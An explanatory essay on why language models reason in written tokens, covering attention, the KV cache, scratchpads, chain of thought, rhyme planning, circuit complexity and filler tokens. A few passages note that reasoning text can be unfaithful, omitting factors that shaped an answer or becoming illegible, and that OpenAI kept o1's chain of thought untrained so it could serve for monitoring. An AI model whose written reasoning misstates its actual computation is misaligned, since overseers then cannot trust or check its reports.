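# Tokens as the Working Memory of Language Models: Why Models Reason in Text, What It Costs and What It Reveals

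## How does a language model write, one token at a time?

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies in small pieces. The model works out one piece, software adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the reply is finished. Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes thousands of words, which has greatly raised their scores on hard mathematics and programming problems. Some researchers describe these written steps as the model's working memory.

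### From text to the next token

A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, which developers settle before they train the model. The vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of models from China that anyone can download, has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In English a token is often a whole word, but words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three tokens, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026).

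Every token in the vocabulary has an index number, and the model begins by replacing each index number in the text with a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the token. These lists then pass through the layers of the network. Each layer is a stage of arithmetic that takes in one list per token and produces an updated list of the same length. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual count at 12 to 96 layers or more, and the mid-sized Qwen3-8B has 36. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with each new question. They differ from the model's weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

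Most of a layer's arithmetic treats each token's list separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions in the text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for it with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired", where *it* means the chicken, and then "too wide", where *it* means the road. The list for *it* has to draw on the lists for *chicken* and *road*. To make this possible, a layer computes three further lists for every position: a query, a key and a value. When it updates position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*. It converts the results into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and then takes the weighted sum of the values:

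outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ · valueⱼ  (over all *j* ≤ *i*)

Positions whose keys match the query well contribute far more than the rest. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel.

The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that each position can read itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this kind of network, the transformer, enforces the rule by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. In the chicken sentence, the model therefore computes the list for *it* without any information about *tired* or *wide*, and the list may contain information about both candidates. The rule also means that adding a token to the end of the text doesn't change the computation at any earlier position.

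One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. The model then converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's example, *all* gets 0.44 and *the* gets 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". Software then picks one token from this distribution, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one.

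The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as its input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula. If Sₖ is the sequence of tokens after *k* rounds and M is the model, including the random draw, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "put this on the end". The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

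### One sum, worked two ways

Take 17 × 24, and suppose for simplicity that each digit and each sign is its own token. If the model answers at once, three forward passes produce the three digits of the answer:

| Pass | Input | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 24 = | 4 |
| 2 | 17 × 24 = 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 × 24 = 40 | 8 |

The first pass is the hardest. Someone working out 17 × 24 on paper would calculate 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them, carrying from the tens into the hundreds, which changes the leading digit from 3 to 4. The model has to write that digit first, so it must arrive at the 4 in a single pass through its layers. It may have memorized the product in training, or it may have some way of estimating it.

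Suppose the model instead writes out its working: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. Counted the same way, with the two commas included, this takes 28 tokens and therefore 28 forward passes, 25 of them before the first digit of the answer. By then, 340 and 68 are already in the input, where the model can attend to them just as it attends to the question, so only one addition remains. But an early mistake can carry through to the answer. If the model had written 78 instead of 68, later passes would have had 78 in their input, and the answer would likely have been 418.

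Current models get a sum this small right either way. Its use here is that every step fits on a line.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so software usually stores them in a KV cache and computes keys and values only for the newest token on each pass. In *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka ran a small model with and without a cache and got exactly the same text, about five times faster with the cache. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

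The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take as input, counting both the prompt and the text the model has written so far. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B has a context window of 32,768 tokens, which an add-on technique can extend to 131,072. Many newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

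In 2021, language models could write passable computer code but struggled to add long numbers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed this partly to the single forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model cannot do more computation on a harder problem before it has to produce an output. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and finally the answer, 86.

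Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out their steps in a scratchpad could do these sums, while models without one failed even at the largest size tested. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one did better the larger they were. Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials. A large model that saw four worked examples in its prompt went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% with a scratchpad, and a smaller one with special training went from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when models were trained on only 374 tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad version got 5% right and direct prediction got 10%. The scratchpad helped on that task only with more training data.

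Early in 2022, weeks after the scratchpad paper, a team at Google found that a large enough model could write out its reasoning without extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model then followed the same format on new questions. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. A model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only answers. When the examples included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

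On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest models. It helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, which worked about as well as no reasoning at all. We would expect this from the loop, since a token can influence only the tokens that come after it. The name "chain of thought" for the written steps comes from this work.

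The next change was to train the chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI did this with o1, a model it announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding exam for American high school students, with one attempt per problem, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before the answer.

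OpenAI gave few details of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason without any human-written examples of reasoning. For each question the model made 16 attempts. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right, and whether the reasoning and the answer sat between the proper markers. Each attempt's score, relative to the other attempts at the same question, then set the size and direction of the adjustment:

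advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, muddled or irrelevant reasoning gets the same credit as clear reasoning if the final answer is correct.

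During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, though the reward included no bonus for length. The model began to check its work and make second attempts, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

Training of this kind rewards the answer and usually leaves the reasoning tokens unconstrained. As Levy and colleagues point out, those tokens can then be anything that helps to produce the answer. R1-Zero's training did include a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but this was a weak constraint because DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 training steps. For R1, the more polished model that followed, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced performance, and a safety reward that covered both the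 reasoning and the answer. OpenAI said that it could not train its policies or users' preferences onto o1's chain of thought if it wanted to use the chain to monitor the model. It also chose not to show users the raw chain.

These results are now dated. OpenAI said as early as 2024 that the best models did so well on GSM8K that the test no longer distinguished between them, and it has since marked o1 for retirement. But developers still train models to write reasoning tokens before they answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they are now the norm. Jurafsky and Martin, in their August 2026 draft, describe modern models as producing chains of thought by default. In September 2026 Raschka wrote that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra "is still a reasoning model", and he expects any language model in the foreseeable future to be one. Some models, such as Qwen3-8B, can also answer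 with reasoning switched off.

### Reasoning tokens and reasoning text

Levy and colleagues argue for distinguishing two terms for the sequence a model writes before its answer. Reasoning tokens are the sequence as the model uses it, index numbers that feed into later forward passes and change their outputs. Reasoning text is the same sequence as a person reads it, with the ordinary meaning of its words. The two seem to match in the worked sum, where a reader sees that 17 × 4 is 68 and the later passes very probably use the 68 as sixty-eight. But nothing in the loop guarantees this match, and a reward for correct answers doesn't require it.

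R1-Zero is a mild example of how tokens can be useful to a model even when they are hard for a person to read. Its reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, but judging by its exam scores, this did little harm to its answers. DeepSeek added the language reward for R1 to address the problem, and holding R1 to one language made that model slightly worse.

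## In what sense are tokens the model's working memory?

R1-Zero's reasoning tokens helped it reach right answers even when people struggled to read them. If such tokens aren't there to explain anything to a reader, we need another account of what they do. Levy and colleagues offer one, called State over Tokens, that is meant to fit three facts: reasoning tokens help produce the answer, a person can sometimes read them as logical steps toward it, and they don't faithfully describe the computation behind it. The evidence for the third includes experiments in which models left out factors that had affected their answers.

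Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are a state, which in computing means the information that one step of a process passes to the next so that the process can continue. A saved chess game, for example, records the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. Two players can resume from it without a record of the earlier moves, and many different games can reach the same position.

### The whiteboard

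The main illustration is a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Someone has to solve the problem, but every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they walked in. In each interval they can read the board, think, and add one word. This repeats until the solution is on the board.

A sensible person in that room would write down intermediate results. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the last one, so the board wouldn't show all the work. They might also use private shorthand. An onlooker could read "CHECK" as an instruction to check the previous step, when the writer meant it to mark where to resume.

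The problem on the board corresponds to the user's prompt, the added words to the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds to the limited computation in one forward pass. The formula for the loop, Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), expresses the same idea. In the earlier multiplication example, the starting state S₀ is the user's input, "17 × 24 =". Some passes later, the state is that question plus "17 × 20 = 340", while the model M is unchanged.

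They draw three observations from the formula. First, the token sequence is the only thing that lasts from one round to the next, so the model must rebuild everything else from it. Second, M receives only Sₖ, so Sₖ determines what M can compute next. This is why a 78 written in place of 68 would carry through to the answer. Third, a token's effect on later computation depends on M, so we can't look it up in a dictionary.

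Treated as a state, the tokens hold information for later computation, whereas a log records what has already happened. In the worked sum, later passes can add 68 to the 340, but the 340 doesn't show whether the model multiplied 17 by 20 or recalled the product from training. A state is also partial. It needs to hold only what the next computation requires, and most of the arithmetic in a forward pass never appears in the text. It works as long as later passes of the same model can use it, however a human interprets the words. Levy and colleagues compare the tokens to a list of Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones. The list is needed to compute the next term but doesn't explain how anyone computed its terms.

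This is why Levy and colleagues object to both of the usual names. "Scratchpad", the term from the 2021 work on addition, brings to mind a person with a pencil, who would still remember which sum they were doing if the paper were taken away halfway through. In Levy and colleagues' account, a language model has no such memory to fall back on, because only the tokens carry state between rounds. "Chain of thought" correctly suggests that the tokens come one after another, but it also suggests that the text contains all of the reasoning. They see the tokens as what passes from one burst of reasoning to the next.

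"Working memory" is a better fit, with two qualifications. First, the loop treats every token alike, so the memory includes the prompt and the answer so far, as well as the reasoning between them. Levy and colleagues single out the reasoning tokens mainly because training usually leaves them unconstrained. Second, the basic loop can only add tokens to the end, so a model can't erase a mistake as a person can on a whiteboard. It has to write a correction later in the text, as R1-Zero did when it wrote "wait" and tried again.

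### What the KV cache keeps

An obvious objection to calling tokens the model's working memory is that the KV cache stays in the computer's memory from one pass to the next and is far larger than the text. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that the cache of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B with about 33 billion weights, holds 131,072 numbers for every token. The model has 64 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 262,144 bytes per token, while the token's own index number would fit in three. Attention at later positions uses these keys and values directly.

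Some researchers therefore locate the model's state in the cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) calls the cache the model's "memory state" and writes each round as

(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where hₜ is the cache after round *t*, xₜ is the newest token and oₜ is the output of the last layer. The older text doesn't appear in this formula at all. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that the cache is an exact internal state in the sense of systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. Given the cache and the incoming token, one can work out the next cache without going back to anything earlier.

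Levy and colleagues reply that the tokens fully determine what is in the cache. In a note to the whiteboard story, they ask us to imagine that before each ten-second interval, the person rereads the board from the beginning and tries to predict each word, repeating the mental work behind it. Keeping a record of that work would save the person effort, but it would add no information beyond what they get from rereading.

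Experiments support the reply. Raschka's small model wrote the same text with and without a cache, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports the same result for every model it tested, as long as the software always picked the most probable token. The paper also tried a smaller cache on Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model. It stored one list of activations per token, which takes 5 kilobytes instead of the 136 needed for the keys and values, and recomputed the keys and values from that list when the model needed them.

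Rounding creates an exception. Computers often run these models with 16-bit numbers, which can't represent every value. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Runs with and without a cache do their additions in different orders, and *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that the tiny differences can build up until the model produces a different token. With 32-bit numbers, the changed tokens disappeared. The equivalence is therefore exact in the mathematics but only approximate on some hardware. This does little to support the objection, because the model doesn't keep its results in these rounding differences.

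But I think the reply proves less than it seems to, because a similar argument would apply to the reasoning tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the first reasoning token, the prompt and that token determine the second, and so on. The chain of thought could then be recomputed from the prompt, so by this standard it adds no information either, yet it makes a large difference to what the model gets right.

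The two cases differ in how long the recomputation takes. Given the text, a single forward pass can rebuild the entire cache, because the model processes all the positions in parallel. Rebuilding a thousand reasoning tokens from the prompt takes a thousand passes in sequence, because each pass needs the token from the one before. Levy and colleagues are right that the cache adds no information to the text, but their critics are also right that it passes completed computation on to later tokens. A token's keys and values can contain results that nobody could find by reading the token.

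### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The clearest example of such a result comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers approximated parts of the model with a more readable network built from 30 million "features", many of which activate for a recognizable concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with *grab it*. They then strengthened or suppressed the same features in the original model to see whether its output changed.

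Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it got to the last word. The features also affected the words in between. The *rabbit* features helped to produce the word *like*, which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit *habit*.

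The team also tried pushing the model towards *green* at each position in turn, which worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either *rabbit* or *green* there, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model originally rhymed this with *night*. With *green* injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

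The token at the planning position is only a line break, with the same index number as any other such line break. The text doesn't mention a rabbit until the end of the second line. Later positions get the plan by attending to the activations at the line break. If the software deleted the cache, the next pass would compute the same plan again, because those activations depend only on the tokens up to that point. So the text determines the plan, but someone reading the text as it appears can't see that the model has already chosen its rhyme.

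Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed the plan in the others, or the model may not always plan. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied more than ten sizes of model from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on that information.

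*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test. To count as a plan, something inside the model must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a representation of *accountant* leads them to write *an* instead of *a* just before it, and removing that representation changes the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Rhyming may also be an easy test, since *What’s the plan?* (2026) points out that fairly simple tools could already write rhymed verse. I think these results establish that some models can carry unwritten plans from one position to another, over about the length of a line. We can't tell from them how far ahead the strongest models of late 2026 plan.

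They also don't show that long reasoning depends mostly on unwritten work. *Reasoning as State Transition* examined how a model's activations change as it reasons, and tested whether the cause was the content of the tokens or the extra computation from writing more of them. The content was the main cause. If the cache did the important work regardless of what the model wrote, we would expect the extra computation to matter more.

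### From the last layer back to the first

So the claim that only tokens persist is true of information but misleading about computation. It is more precise to say that in a standard transformer, the sampled token is the only path from the last layer back to the first.

The reason is that each layer takes its input from the layer below it, at the same position and at earlier ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 64 layers for Qwen3-32B. Suppose a useful result first appears in the output of layer 40. Later positions can use it only from layer 41 up. If layer 50 at a later position combines it with something else, the new result is available only from layer 51 up. Attention can carry results far forward through the text, but each step that builds on an earlier one has to happen in a higher layer, so the chain can't continue past layer 64.

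The output of layer 64, the term oₜ in the formula from *Bottlenecked Transformers*, is therefore used only to set the probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token and feeds it in at layer 1, and the model can use all 64 layers again. A calculation with 100 steps, each needing its own layer and the previous step's result, can't fit into one pass of this model, however many numbers the cache holds. It could fit into two passes if the model could write down an intermediate result. Theorists have proved for some constructions that writing tokens in this way expands what a transformer can compute.

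Each token also carries very little information. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A token from a vocabulary of 151,669 therefore carries at most about 17.2 bits. The configuration file for the smaller Qwen3-8B on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, reserves 151,936 places, slightly more than the vocabulary needs, but the limit is still about 17.2 bits.

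At each position, a layer of Qwen3-32B passes a list of 5,120 numbers to the next layer. Qwen's published files for the model total 65.5 gigabytes, or 16 bits for each of its 32.76 billion weights. If the activations use the same precision, one list can hold 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 bits, nearly 4,800 times as much as a token.

| What passes on | Where it goes | Room in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | From the last layer to the first layer of the next pass | About 17 bits |
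| One list of activations | From one layer to the next, at the same position | 81,920 bits |
| Keys and values for one token | To later positions, within each layer | 2,097,152 bits |

These figures are upper limits, and the real amounts are smaller. The numbers in a list of activations aren't independent, and their last few digits may be little more than rounding error. A token rarely carries its full 17 bits either, because most text is fairly predictable. After "So long and thanks for", the word *all* had a probability of 0.44 in the textbook example, so seeing it adds only about 1.2 bits for anyone who already knew the probabilities. Reasonable corrections would change the ratio but are unlikely to close a gap this large.

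The next pass turns the token into a list of 5,120 numbers, but this does not restore the information lost when the token was chosen, because the model looks the list up in a table and a given token always gets the same one. If the last layer had rated *all* at 0.44 and *the* at 0.33, the list for *all* would not show that *the* was a close second. Later passes can still attend to the activations in which that near tie formed, but only from layers above those that produced them.

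A model can carry more information into later passes by writing more tokens, but a thousand tokens hold at most about 17,200 bits, roughly a fifth of what one list of activations can hold. This limit hardly matters for arithmetic. The number 340 takes only a few tokens to write, and later passes require nothing else from the multiplication. The limit would matter more for a result with no short description, such as a rough impression of which of several hundred approaches look promising. Some experimental designs raise the limit by feeding activations back to the first layer in place of tokens.

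### Files and tools

Many models now work as agents, which means that software lets them run programs, search the web and edit files over many rounds. A file stays on disk after the text that produced it has dropped out of the context window, so here something other than the current token sequence does persist. In the usual arrangement, though, the model wrote the file as tokens, and its contents affect the model again only when software puts them back into the input, also as tokens. The same goes for the results of a tool. If *r* is the text that a program returns, the software extends the state in much the same way as the model does:

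S′ = S ⊕ *r*

In the whiteboard room, this would be like having a filing cabinet and an assistant who copies pages from it onto the board. The cabinet could hold far more than the board, but the person solving the problem could still read only the board.

An agent's state therefore includes text that the model didn't write, and some of it may never appear on the user's screen. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) describes how a model provider converts a developer's messages into tokens and adds others, including descriptions of the available tools, in ways that the developer can't see. With reasoning models, the provider often hides the reasoning tokens too, and may supply other informational text in their place. In such cases the visible conversation is only part of the sequence S from which the model computes its next token.

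## Why do hard problems need written steps?

A chain of 100 steps may be too long for one pass of a 64-layer model, but many calculations that look like long chains have shorter versions. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 additions in a row. Someone with enough helpers could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. A problem's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the last. For this sum, it is at most 10. Whether a model has to write out its work depends largely on how the problem's serial depth compares with the model's number of layers.

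### Six lookups in a table

Suppose the prompt contains the following table and asks the model to start at 1 and apply it six times.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The answer is 5, reached through 4, 6, 2, 7 and 3. A model that writes down each result needs only one lookup per token. The last token in the text is always the current number, so attention can find the entry for that number and copy the number it leads to. The same few layers do this on every pass, so a model that can do six lookups can also do 600, as long as it makes no mistakes.

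A model that answers at once has to fit all six lookups into a single pass. If each lookup takes one layer, the final position can hold 4 after the first layer, 6 after the second, and so on, reaching 5 after the sixth. A model with only four layers would get as far as 7.

The model can take a shortcut by composing the table with itself. Since 1 leads to 4 and 4 leads to 6, two steps take 1 to 6. The model can work out the other six entries the same way, in parallel, to get a table for two steps. Composing that table with itself gives a table for four steps.

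| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After 2 steps | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| After 4 steps | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Six steps can be split into two steps and then four. The two-step table leads from 1 to 6, and the four-step table leads from 6 to 5. This takes three rounds instead of six, two to build the tables and one to combine them. Each further round doubles the number of steps covered, so the depth needed grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. A chain of 64 steps takes 6 rounds, and a chain of a million takes about 20. The method does extra work because every round fills in seven entries and the answer uses only one or two of them.

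This table has an even better shortcut. Since 5 leads back to 1, the seven numbers form a loop, and 1,000 steps end in the same place as 6 (1,000 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6). That shortcut fails if the prompt lists 1,000 different tables to apply in order, but composing neighbouring tables in pairs still works and takes about 10 rounds. For some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary arrangement of logic gates where each gate may depend on the one before, nobody knows how to cut the number of sequential steps to anything like its logarithm.

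### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists state these limits in terms of circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output. Its size is the number of gates, which corresponds to the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the time needed when all gates that can run in parallel do so. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists take one circuit for each input length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. In the circuit classes below, size can grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

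| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | Depth that grows with log *n*; at most two inputs per gate | Composing a list of rearrangements of five items |
| L | A program whose memory grows with log *n* | Finding whether two-way roads connect two towns |
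| P | A program whose running time is a polynomial in *n* | Working out the output of any circuit |

Each class contains all the classes above it in the table.

Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them up across positions and applies a few simple functions, all of which circuits with majority gates can do in a fixed depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text, which is just enough to distinguish positions in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the research since then and finds that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC⁰.

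Real hardware has fixed precision and rounds after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that these conditions tighten the limit further, so that a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. This class doesn't include parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, so the transformer can't count the 1s in long enough inputs.

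Composing the 1,000 different tables belongs in the NC¹ row. Suppose each table rearranges five items. Composing a list of these tables is among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a simple AC⁰ circuit can translate any other problem in the class into it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length without writing intermediate steps.

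### What writing adds

The power a transformer gains from written steps depends on how many it can write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed this gain for several rates at which the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
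| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to *n* | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The third of these results covers the list of rearrangements, because a machine only has to remember the current order of five items. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer needs written steps to find whether a chain of one-way roads leads from one town to another, and a quadratic number of steps is enough.

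"Exactly" in the last row combines two results. A transformer can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary program can run each pass in polynomial time, and a polynomial number of such passes still takes polynomial time. It can solve every problem in P because it can simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time as its head moves along a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new internal state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

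To take the next step, the model needs the symbol now under the head, but no token holds an up-to-date copy of the tape. The model adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, then attends to the most recent token that wrote something there. In this mathematical version of Levy and colleagues' whiteboard, the tokens are a list of changes, and each pass rebuilds from them the small part of the machine's state that it needs.

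The construction relies on three idealizations. Attention must give equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the others. Each position may attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The model also needs a slightly more general form of normalization, the operation that rescales activations between layers. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely impractical.

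Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate a circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. Take a circuit with two inputs that applies NOT to the first input and then AND to the result and the second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate. On the next pass it attends to that 1 and to the second input, and writes 1 for the AND gate. Writing a token returns the result to the first layer, so each pass computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is. The proof works for a transformer with fixed precision, but it stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each token's position and allows a different transformer for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one transformer for all lengths.

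A few written steps add almost nothing to what a model can compute, because a wide circuit could check every possible chain of steps in parallel. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. The circuit could work out what the model would do after each one, then pick the chain the model would have written. In general, log₂ *n* such tokens allow only *n* chains, and Li and colleagues used this argument to show that a logarithmic number of steps leaves a fixed-precision transformer within AC⁰. But 1,000 tokens allow about 10³⁰¹ chains, too many for any circuit of realistic size to cover.

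Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on some of these problems. On rearrangements of five items, models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time in most runs, about what guessing among five numbers would give. Models that wrote each intermediate result solved the task. Written steps also give a model more to learn from in training, which alone might have explained the gain. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions, without feeding those results back in as tokens. These models still failed on the rearrangements, but they did much better at adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7. That problem is in TC⁰, and shallow models handled it for inputs of moderate length.

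### Dots in place of steps

Writing tokens also gives a model more computation, whatever the tokens are. To separate this effect from that of the reasoning itself, researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2022, and their models did no better with dots than when answering immediately.

Each dot adds a position where the model computes activations at every layer. But the dot is the same whatever the last layer computed on the previous pass, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Software can add all the dots in advance and run them through the model together. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can do in sequence between question and answer.

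The extra width can be useful. In the table of seven numbers, for example, the entry for 1 comes first in the prompt, so it can't attend to the later entry for 4, and the model can't compose the table at the entries' own positions. Seven dots after the table can attend to all of it, and each can hold one entry of the two-step table. Another seven dots can hold the four-step table. The dots give the model room to store the results, but composing the tables takes as many rounds as before, and each round still needs its own layer.

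In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for tasks where this kind of width would matter. In the main one, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both places. A layer of attention compares positions in pairs, but 3SUM requires checking triples, and a list of 12 strings has 220 of them. With dots, each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third string brings that sum to zero.

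The team trained a model with 4 layers and 34 million weights from scratch. On lists of 6 strings, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it got 100% right with dots and 66% without them, which is close to chance. The version without dots had trained for five times as long. A second task was to count matching pairs in a disguised list. The model scored 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

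The researchers then froze all of a trained model except its final attention layer, which they retrained with access to fewer of the dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available and reached 98% with about 60% of them. This suggests that the activations at the dots held intermediate results that the answer depended on.

But models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71%. To succeed, they also needed examples that wrote out the sums of all the pairs, so that each step could be done independently. Pfau and colleagues also tried examples closer to human reasoning, in which what to check next depends on the result of the last check. The model failed to use the dots in eight of nine of these runs. Most reasoning in ordinary text has this dependent form and can't be spread across a row of dots.

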